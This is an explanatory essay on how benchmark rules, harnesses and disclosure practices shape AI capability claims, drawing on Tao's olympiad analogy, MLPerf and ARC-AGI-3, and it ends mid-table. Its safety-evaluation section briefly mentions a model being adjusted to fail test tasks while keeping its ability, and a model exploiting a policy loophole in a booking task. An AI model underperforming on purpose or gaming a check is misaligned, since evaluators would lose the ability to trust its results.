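# Benchmark rules and AI capability claims: specifying tools, resources and changed conditions in advance

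## What a benchmark score says and why it needs rules

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed method of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do and to compare it with other systems. One widely used example, SWE-bench Verified, consists of bug reports from popular Python software projects. The AI system gets a bug report and the project's code and has to fix the bug. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. The score is the percentage of bug reports for which the system's solution passes.

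Besides the marking method, a benchmark score depends on decisions about what software surrounds the AI, how long it may work, how many tries it gets, whether it may search the web and whether a person may step in. These decisions make up the benchmark's rule set, and changing any of them can change the score even when the AI stays the same.

### Basic terms

The *model* is the trained network alone. It takes in and produces text as *tokens*, each about the size of a short word or a fragment of a long one. To open a file or run a program, it needs a *harness* (many writers say "scaffold"), the software that gives the model its task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and keeps a record of what has happened so far. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a harness around the company's Claude models. A *tool* is anything the model can use beyond its own text,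 such as a web search or a program that executes code. The model, harness, tools and settings together form the *system*, and a benchmark always tests a system, even when only the model appears in the headline.

An *attempt* is one run at one task. Models give different outputs on different runs, so evaluators often make several attempts and must choose how to count them. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, *pass^k*, which is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a system solves a task three times in four, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

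*Test-time compute* is the computing a system uses while answering, as opposed to the computing used to train it. The amount varies enormously. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company's o1 model had worked for seconds before answering and that a newer experimental model worked for hours. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the remarks in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*.

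Test sets come in three kinds, according to who can see the tasks. Anyone can read a *public* set, such as the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. A *semi-private* set stays off the internet, but the evaluator has to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model, so the company could in principle keep them. Almost nobody sees a *private* set. The US standards institute NIST started a testing programme in 2026 that relies on such blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hiding the tasks is meant to prevent *contamination*, which is a system's exposure to the questions or answers in training or during the test. Contamination can raise a system's score above what it would reach on unseen tasks.

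### Tao's olympiad team

The mathematician Terence Tao made the best-known argument for taking these rules seriously in three short posts in July 2025. AI companies had just tried their models on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Tao argued that the capability of current AI varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance the AI receives and on how people report the results. He therefore cautioned against the tempting view that capability is "a singular quantity" and that a given task is either within AI's reach or not.

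He illustrated this with the human contest. Each country sends six students and a team leader, often a professional mathematician. On each of two days, the students get four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper. They may ask the invigilators about the wording of a problem, but they may not talk to one another or to the leader. The leader takes no part in the exam but argues for their marks afterwards. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points out of 42, equal to five perfect solutions out of six.

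The posts, which *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* quotes in full, then describe seven changes the leader makes to relax the conditions. The leader gives the students several days for each problem. Tao adds a science-fiction version that is closer to test-time compute, in which an expensive, energy-intensive machine gives the students months or years while four and a half hours pass in the hall. The leader rewrites the problems in a form the students find easier before they start. The students get calculators, algebra software, proof assistants (programs that check a proof line by line), textbooks and the internet. All six work on the same problem at once and share partial progress and dead ends. The leader hints at promising approaches and intervenes when a student spends too long on a hopeless one. Each student hands in a solution, and the leader submits only the best of the six. If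 no solution is satisfactory, the leader submits nothing and quietly withdraws, so that nobody learns the team took part.

In all seven versions the students, not the leader, produced the solutions, and a press release saying so would be accurate. Yet Tao thinks that students who might not even reach bronze consistently under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. Two of his changes, picking the best of six solutions and withdrawing silently, affect only what the jury sees, not how well the students do mathematics. Picking the best of several solutions is ordinary practice in AI. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, drew the same comparison in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, describing a "best-of-n" strategy in which a model generates several solutions, grades them itself and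 keeps the strongest.

Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and the students, unless the testing followed a controlled method that the competing teams had not chosen themselves. He also said that he would not comment on any self-reported competition result whose methodology "was not disclosed in advance of the competition". In a later edit, he added that he did not have any single result in mind. One of the olympiad's graders went a little further in *IMO 2025* (2025) and asked for public test parameters set by an arbiter outside the AI companies.

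The olympiad team is only an analogy, so "several orders of magnitude" needs other support. *metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from the evaluation organisation METR, provides some. It treats capability as a curve *s*(*x*), where *s* is the score a system reaches after spending *x* in money, tokens or time. A benchmark score is then one point on the curve. If the curve flattens early, one point at a reasonable level of spending is enough, and Tao's worry about resources mostly goes away. If it keeps climbing, the score depends heavily on where the evaluator stopped. The note quotes figures for AlphaCode, an older programming system, whose accuracy rose from near 0% on a single try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

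Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they mattered mainly for ranking models that were already close together. He argued that nearly any high-school student given all of these advantages, except proof assistants, internet searches and very obvious hints, would still almost always score zero. That seems right, and it limits Tao's argument, because generous rules alone cannot produce olympiad proofs. But Mowshowitz leaves out the advantages that would help a weak student most, and he can do so only because he takes it as confirmed that the AI models had no outside tools or internet access. His reading of the result therefore depends on knowing what the rules allowed.

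It might seem that a larger benchmark would average such differences away. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, explain why it does not. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error with a mean of zero. For AI systems Jo and Wilson write the result on task *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the underlying ability on that task and εᵢ is the random error. The terms between them are shifts caused by the phrasing of the question (*x*), by settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's output (*h*) and by the context, for example the standing instructions that the model receives (*c*). More tasks shrink the average of the random errors. They do nothing to a shift that the same settings produce on every task, which is why evaluators have to fix those settings and report them.

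### The six parts of a capability claim

A complete capability claim has this form: system *S*, run under conditions *C*, succeeds on tasks *T*, as judged by rule *G*, at rate *p* with a stated uncertainty, on date *d*. Reynolds (2026) uses a similar scheme in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, with fields for the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

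Each part needs more detail than it usually gets. *S* needs more than a product name. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers for the exact model version, and for the access date if they use the model over the internet, because providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. *C* covers time, money, tokens, attempts, tools and human help. For *T*, Reynolds wants the rule used to select the test cases, not just a list of them or a label such as "legal tasks", because without the rule readers can't tell which new cases resemble the old ones.

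*G* can determine whether the same result counts as a pass or a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" under the written marking scheme, although it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. One success is not enough to establish the rate *p*. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that one completed run can show that something is feasible while telling us little about how often it goes wrong. The number of tasks also matters. Fourteen successes on 20 tasks and 350 on 500 are both 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 85% for the small test and 66% to 74% for the large one. The date *d* matters because scores can change quickly. By Anthropic's account, scores on SWE-bench Verified went from 40% to over 80% in a single year.

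An invented headline, "AI fixes 70% of software bugs", gives a value for *p* but no uncertainty and almost no other information. The table shows two invented ways to fill in what is missing.

| Part | Headline | Filling A | Filling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System *S* | "AI" | An unreleased model in a harness that its developer tuned for this benchmark | A product on general sale, with default settings |
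| Conditions *C* | Missing | Ten attempts per bug, web access, no spending limit | One attempt per bug, no web access, $5 and one hour at most, no human help |
| Tasks *T* | "software bugs" | 500 old bugs from famous Python projects, with the fixes already online | 200 bugs, a random sample of those reported inside one company last quarter |
| Judging rule *G* | "fixes" | At least one of the ten attempts passes the project's tests | The company's engineers accept the change without knowing who wrote it |
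| Rate *p* | 70% | 70% (66–74%) | 70% (63–76%) |
| Date *d* | Missing | March 2026 | November 2026 |

Under filling A, 70% is a pass@10 figure, and the average success rate of a single attempt could be anywhere from about 11% to 70%. If all the bugs were equally hard and each attempt had an independent chance *q* of success, then 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.7, which makes *q* about 11%. The average is higher if some bugs are harder than others, and it reaches 70% if the system always fixes seven bugs in ten and never fixes the other three. The system may also have found the published fixes on the web or been trained on them. A programmer with a new bug may have no test to identify which of ten attempts works.

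Filling B is much closer to how most readers would understand the headline. An engineering manager at that company could use it for planning. But it covers only one company's bugs, so a firm with older code or another programming language would have to run its own test.

### Rules disclosed before, after or never

Even if a claim includes all six parts, readers can't tell from it when the evaluators settled them. The evaluators may publish the rules before the test, with the results, or never, and readers can infer different things in each case.

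If evaluators publish their rules before running a test, they can't have fitted those rules to the results. Researchers in many fields do this and call it preregistration, and NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls it best practice for AI evaluations too. For example, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on March 25, 2026, including the criteria for which future models would qualify, and then ran it on six models that came out later, so its researchers could not have tuned the protocol to those models. A preregistered test can still be a bad one, and readers still need evidence that the evaluators kept to their plan.

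OpenAI disclosed the conditions of its olympiad result only when it announced the score. It said that its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, from the official problem statements, and that three former medallists had graded the proofs. This disclosure is useful because it fills in much of *C* and *G* and gives others something to check. But readers have to take it on trust, and cannot tell whether the company would have reported a worse result, or the same result under other rules. The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* reported that the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods, including the amount of computing and any human involvement.

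Selecting which result to report after seeing the scores can inflate a benchmark result, whoever does it. Suppose a system solves each task half of the time, and the benchmark has 20 tasks. The chance that it scores 70% or more in one run is about 6%. If its developer makes ten independent runs and reports the best, that chance rises to about 45%. Publishing a plan beforehand to make one run, or to average all ten, would have prevented this selection, but even an honest and detailed description of the best run does not.

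If the rules are never published, the conclusions a reader can draw depend on whether the output can be checked independently. On August 1, 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed ten mathematical results that OpenAI had released with versions in the proof-checking language Lean. Those proofs are correct whatever the conditions were, so the system can produce proofs of that kind. But Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the prompts or how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. Without the number of failures, readers can't calculate the rate *p* or estimate what the next problem would cost.

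No such proof exists for a claim about reliability. Sellers of AI tools for legal research advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) but offered no test results. One advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". According to Reynolds, a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

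## Deciding which question the test should answer

Even rules published before a test can be wrong for the claim an evaluator wants to make, because a rule that helps answer one question can distort the answer to another. Allowing ten attempts at each software bug makes sense if a researcher wants to know whether a system can fix such bugs at all, but the results would mislead a company that needs the first fix to work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark or scoring method.

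### Four kinds of claim

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do need strong *elicitation*, which means working on the prompts, tools, computing and sometimes further training until the model performs as well as they can make it. Their rules have to fix the tasks and the marking, keep the final tasks out of the tuning, and forbid hints that give away an answer. Almost everything else should stay free so that the evaluators can adapt it to each model. Readers easily mistake the resulting score for what an ordinary user would get. The score is also only a lower limit on the model's best performance, because another team with a better harness might do better.

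A like-for-like comparison of models needs the same tasks and the same marking for all of them. It is less clear whether it also needs the same prompts. NAAIMES makes that depend on the purpose of the test, since a model's score with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. Model A might score 60% and model B 55% with a shared prompt, but 62% and 70% with prompts tuned for each. Evaluators can defend either giving every model the same prompt or spending the same number of hours tuning each model's prompt and letting the wording differ. But many readers would conclude from the shared-prompt result that A is the more capable model, when it shows only that A does better with that prompt.

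A test of a product as sold should hold fixed everything the customer gets, including the version, default settings, safety filters and usage limits. A refusal to do a legitimate task counts as a failure, even if the model could have done it. The testers may not improve the system, but their requests should vary as much as real customers' do. NAAIMES also warns that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one accepts only shorter inputs or stores the model's numbers less precisely. A poor score for the product therefore doesn't show that the underlying model is poor.

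To measure how useful a system is in real work, researchers compare how people do with and without it. These comparisons are called *human uplift studies*, which NAAIMES lists as a separate method from automated testing. The rules specify the tasks, the outcome and what the comparison group may use, such as an ordinary internet search, and ideally require that people be assigned to the groups at random. Participants with access to the AI decide when to use it and how far to trust it.

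A system's score on its own isn't enough to judge its usefulness, which also depends on how long people take to check its work. Suppose a system correctly fixes 70% of bugs, and a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix one by hand. If checking each fix takes 25 minutes and always exposes a bad one, which the programmer then redoes by hand, the average bug takes 25 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 63 minutes, which is slower than not using the system.

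### What a success and a failure show

Saying that a system can do a task means, roughly, that it succeeds under at least some conditions. One success proves this, but a failure doesn't disprove it, because the system might have succeeded with another prompt, more time or a different tool. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions even more trivial possible causes, such as chance variation in the output, ambiguous wording and trouble extracting the answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

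Repeating the test helps only a little. If a system fails all of 20 independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 14% (the 95% upper limit, from 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). More attempts would lower that limit, but only for the rules used in those attempts, so even after a thousand failures without a calculator, we wouldn't know how the system would do with one.

A success is evidence of ability only if it didn't come from luck or from having seen the answer before. A program that picks tokens at random could in principle print a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. Luck is a serious concern on a four-option multiple-choice question but negligible on a ten-page proof, where the greater worry is that the system has seen the proof before.

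*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accounts for luck by setting a threshold. A task is within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it within a given computing budget is at least δ, a level that represents reliable success. If the chance is vanishingly small, the model effectively cannot do the task. One clean success is no longer enough under this stricter definition, because a model with a 5% chance will also succeed occasionally. The choice of definition again depends on the claim. A safety evaluator may care about a 5% chance that would be useless to an employer, because a single working cyberattack can do great harm.

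The asymmetry is reversed for claims of perfection. One invented citation refutes a seller's promise of "100% hallucination-free" legal research, but no finite number of correct citations can prove it.

### Strong elicitation in safety tests

Failures matter most when someone wants to rely on them. A developer may release a model partly because it failed to plan a cyberattack in testing. If it failed because of a clumsy prompt, users may soon find one that works. Safety evaluators therefore try hard to make the model succeed, so that a failure is some evidence that the model can't do the task.

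Guidelines for safety evaluators from 2024 gave two further reasons. Someone might steal a model, or download a public one, and retrain it. A developer might also adjust a model so that it fails the particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Under the guidelines, evaluators first used practice tasks to improve the harness and the model's training, then ran a separate test set and sorted the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

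A failure was *spurious* if it had an easy fix that would work everywhere, as when the harness cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds. Evaluators could fix such a failure even during the final test, or count the run as a success. A *real* failure had no obvious fix. If a model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, for example, evaluators tried to improve the model on the practice tasks but let any remaining failures stand in the final test. The guidelines also described *tradeoffs*, where a fix for one task might hurt performance on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but without those checks it may make mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators could fix these failures during the final test, or work on them in practice and accept what remained.

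In a safety test, counting a failed run as a success errs on the side of caution, because the aim is to avoid calling a dangerous model harmless. In a comparison of products, it would be cheating. The guidelines also called for evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to improve it. But the guidelines' writers had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and they described their advice as reasoned guesses.

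The 2026 guide from NAAIMES gives elicitation the broader purpose of measuring capabilities at the level relevant to the evaluator's question, which need not be the maximum. The guide divides the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on perhaps two to five tasks, tune prompts and settings on about 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. The guide describes tuning on the tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

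This separation makes the score less precise. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a quarter held back for scoring is 50 tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is then about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the full set. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can use a much smaller share for tuning. The guide focuses on automatically marked tests and refers evaluators elsewhere for the problems of systems that carry out long tasks with tools.

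### What it is to have a capability

To separate spurious failures from real ones, we need some idea of what it means for a model to have a capability. An old answer in philosophy is that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this to AI. Roughly, a model can do a kind of task if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt and harness. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if addition best explains its output, whether or not it intends to add them.

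Evaluators can test how a model reached an answer by changing the question. Suppose a model outputs 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its output should change when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when the wording becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". Suppose the prompt also contains an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The answer is still correct, but it won't change with the numbers, so it isn't evidence that the model is adding. The same check can expose memorised benchmark answers, because a model that has only memorised them tends to go wrong when the details change.

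The analysis separates how often a model attempts tasks from how often it succeeds when it tries, which an ordinary score combines. If a model gets 100 tasks, refuses 40 and solves 45 of the other 60, it scores 45% but succeeds in 75% of its attempts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces the number of attempts and may leave the 75% unchanged. However, the 75% overstates the model's ability if the refused tasks were the harder ones. Evaluators must also define an attempt beforehand, or they could exclude failures by deciding that the model wasn't really trying.

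The standard objection is that the analysis gives the wrong answer for something that cannot try. Suppose a model is trained so thoroughly that no prompt could lead it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, so the analysis credits it with an ability it seems to have lost. Defenders can add a requirement that some action open to the model would lead to hate speech. Critics of the same requirement in the theory of human abilities argue that it doesn't solve the problem.

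Evaluators don't need to settle what "can" means if they are clear about what they are claiming. For a buyer, a model that never attempts a task can't do it. A safety evaluator also has to ask whether someone could retrain the model to attempt the task again, which can't be answered by defining "can".

Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between *competence*, the knowledge or capacity inside a system, and *performance*, what the system does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply this distinction to machines as they do to infants and animals. In psychologists' experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as though surprised, so they apparently knew that unsupported things fall. Babies still drop their toys as if they knew nothing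 about gravity, perhaps because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees might fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone compares Nim with nine image-recognition networks that other researchers trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine performed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, so the answer format can't explain the result.

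How an evaluator questions a language model can change the result. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study by Hu and Frank of whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method is to ask the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, since a model may be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

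People can use the distinction to excuse almost any failure. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles in which the solver must see how one string of letters changes and apply the same change to another. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person at these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the resulting drop in performance as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

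Both sides in this dispute can accept every score. They disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested or only an obstacle to showing it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, partly to answer the complaint that "knowledge" is a human notion that doesn't fit machines. The definition does answer it, but someone still has to decide which conditions are ideal. A benchmark's designers can do so when they define the task. They should allow the interpreter if they don't want to measure counting, and forbid it if they do.

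Whichever question they choose, benchmark designers should be as lenient with people as with machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing human slips as mere performance errors while treating a model's slips as proof that it lacks the ability. If the gap between competence and performance in people is narrower than many linguists assume, human errors should also count as evidence about ability.

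### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

One set of rules can't serve both a like-for-like comparison and a search for the best possible result. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for computer systems that run or train AI models, therefore has two divisions. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* measures how fast a system produces results with a trained model. In the *closed division*, all entrants use the same model as the official reference version, so that buyers can compare hardware platforms or software frameworks "apples-to-apples". In the *open division*, they may use a different model or retraining. Accuracy requirements don't apply there, according to Dell Technologies, so an entrant can trade some accuracy for speed.

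The requirements for submission and review apply to the open division too, unless MLCommons states otherwise. A separate label shows whether readers could get the system themselves. "Available" means that every component can be bought, or rented in the cloud. "Preview" means that the system must qualify as available by the next round. A third category covers experimental and internal equipment.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* extend the rules to advertising. A company that compares an open result with a closed one must identify every reason the open result would not have qualified as closed. It must also mark any unreviewed score as unverified. MLCommons can require a company to take down an offending claim within three business days, and can bar it from submitting future results for review.

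Most entrants choose the comparable format. In the round that AIwire (2025) reported in April, 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results, and most of the activity was in the closed division for data centres. On Llama 2 70B, one of the benchmark's language models, the median score had doubled in a year and the best was 3.3 times as fast. Because the model was the same, nobody could have achieved those gains by substituting an easier one.

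A division label records what the rules allowed, which may be more than an entrant used. AMD stated that its open-division results in a later round met all the requirements of the closed division. If so, they were comparable with closed results, but readers couldn't tell that from the "open" label alone.

Much of this would work for capability tests. Evaluators could publish one table for models tested under identical conditions and another for systems their developers had tuned freely, and require every press release to name the table it cites. The availability labels would be useful too, because developers often announce results for models that nobody outside the company can use. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, already has two official harnesses.

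The closed division is harder to copy. MLPerf can hold the model constant because it tests the equipment that runs the model. A capability test measures the model, so its closed division would have to fix the harness, tools and budget instead. No harness suits every model equally well, so a low score could reflect a poor match between model and harness. A capability test also has to keep its inputs secret to guard against contamination, whereas publishing the inputs of a speed test does little harm. Two divisions would not cover all four kinds of claim. An "available" label means that a system is on sale, but a test of the product would still have to use its default settings, and measuring its usefulness would still take a study of people at work.

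## The software around the model

Evaluators who give every model the same harness still have to choose which harness to use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the benchmark's two official harnesses and 99.9% with the other. The model and the games were the same, but one harness passed on much more of the model's earlier work from one move to the next.

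In March 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. According to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score for each level is based on the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system takes, squared, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. A system that forgets what it has learned and has to explore again therefore scores badly, even if it finishes the level.

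### What a harness does on each turn

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. If it works out that a certain key rotates an object, that information is lost unless the harness includes it in the next prompt.

The harness builds that prompt at the start of each turn, usually from standing instructions, a record of earlier turns and the current state of the game. The instructions can affect how much the model writes down. ARC Prize's launch prompt ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", which only hinted that the reply could hold notes as well as an action. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited such notes. Designers also choose how much of the game to show the model. Some actions set off an animation of several grids. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent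 that gets only the first and last grids or a selection of frames, so it may miss something that happened in between.

Most leading models then write private reasoning, followed by a short visible reply. The reasoning can be very long, and companies usually hide it from customers. The harness has to keep the reasoning or drop it. If it copies only the visible reply into the record, the next prompt contains the move but not the plan behind it or the ideas the model has already ruled out.

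Next, the harness finds the action in the reply and executes it. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* accepts either plain text that names an action or a structured reply, and it prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid. Some harnesses execute several actions from one reply. This saves requests, but the remaining actions may still run after the first has an unexpected effect.

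The record eventually outgrows the model's *context window*, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. A single ARC-AGI-3 grid has 4,096 cells. The simplest remedy is *truncation*, which drops the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness did this once the record passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, at most 42 grids fit within that limit. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so even an efficient player would lose the beginning of the level before reaching the end. The model would also lose its old notes unless it kept copying them into its latest reply.

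*Compaction* replaces the older part of the record with a much shorter summary, but the model loses whatever the summary omits. A harness can also store information outside the context window. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which the model can open again after its context window has been emptied. An entry from the research group Tufa Labs drops its oldest messages but, according to ARC Prize, keeps the game state in Python variables that the model can still inspect.

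### Harness effects on SWE-bench Verified

The choice of harness also affects scores on ordinary programming tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the AI companies, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs. Switching only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those figures are percentage points, they amount to 55 and 75 bugs. Epoch AI found that the harness had a larger effect than any other choice in setting up such a benchmark, especially on weaker models.

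A harness has far fewer ways to lower a model's score when the model answers each question in a single response. Epoch AI also varied the prompt and the amount of randomness in the model's output on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance alone could produce with so few questions.

Even the way a harness connects to the model can affect the score. Companies offer their models through an *API*, an interface for other people's software, and many evaluators use an older OpenAI-style format because nearly every provider supports it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the older format on tau-bench, in which the model interacts with a simulated user.

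Epoch AI recommends using a standardised harness to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. It warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

A programming system can find its earlier edits by reopening the project's files. A system playing ARC-AGI-3 can see the current grid, but the rules it has inferred exist only in its reasoning and notes. This difference probably explains why the harness has changed scores much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on SWE-bench Verified.

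### ARC Prize's rule against custom harnesses

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. ARC Prize had tested them all with the same short prompt and no tools, and it barred custom harnesses from the official leaderboard. The launch paper describes this setup as having no harness, although some software still had to send the grids to the models and carry out their actions. People who built their own harnesses could report their scores on a separate community leaderboard.

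ARC Prize wanted the official score to reflect how a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. Someone who knows the public games can write that knowledge into a harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the public games. It excluded public-set scores from the official leaderboard. A harness can also contain strategies that suit this kind of game, including games its designers have never seen. The score would then partly measure the designers' intelligence, and the gain might not carry over to other kinds of task.

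François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, defended the rule on X. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, he argued that ordinary people can do the tasks without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent AI shouldn't need hand-crafted prompts.

The launch paper also reported tests of a harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves. The researchers developed it on three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. The paper concluded that gains from such harnesses on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder described TR87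 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one.

However, neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on. The two scores show that the harness helped with one new game and not with another, which is much weaker evidence for the rule. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar harness from the same four researchers at 50.2% on the whole public set. Even if it scored 100% on the three practice games, it must have averaged at least about 43% on the other 22. Unless the researchers had since tuned it on those 22 games, much of their method transferred to them.

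The annual ARC Prize competition provides a stricter test, because ARC Prize runs the finished entries on private games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. Entrants also train their models, so the score isn't due to the harness alone, but it shows that systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on ARC-AGI-3 games that are new to them. ARC Prize's other objection still applies, since the result doesn't show whether the same systems would be any better at something else.

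### OpenAI's two settings

In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but failed to turn it into a plan. In one game, it identified a mirror effect, then kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize called this a "failure to compress" and treated it as a weakness of the model.

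OpenAI examined the attempts of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and put much of the blame on the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. As the record grew, truncation also removed the older moves. A model in that position might well keep reopening questions it had already answered. OpenAI's analysis of Sol doesn't prove that ARC Prize misjudged GPT-5.5, but it provides another explanation for the same behaviour.

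OpenAI then ran the games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming assistant. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other replaces truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The 38.3% was achieved with both settings together, so it can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

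### Comparing 7.8%, 38.3% and 30.2%

The official leaderboard gave Sol 7.8%, not 13.3%. The leaderboard uses the semi-private games, while OpenAI used the public ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Sol's official score for each set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 7.8% with OpenAI's 38.3%, although the two scores came from different sets of games, and attributed the low score to the discarded reasoning. It also reported that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. The Opus 5 figure is a verified leaderboard score from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that a short testing window allowed only one level of reasoning effort, "high".

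| Model | Score | Task set | Harness | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | Max |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | ARC Prize's | Max |
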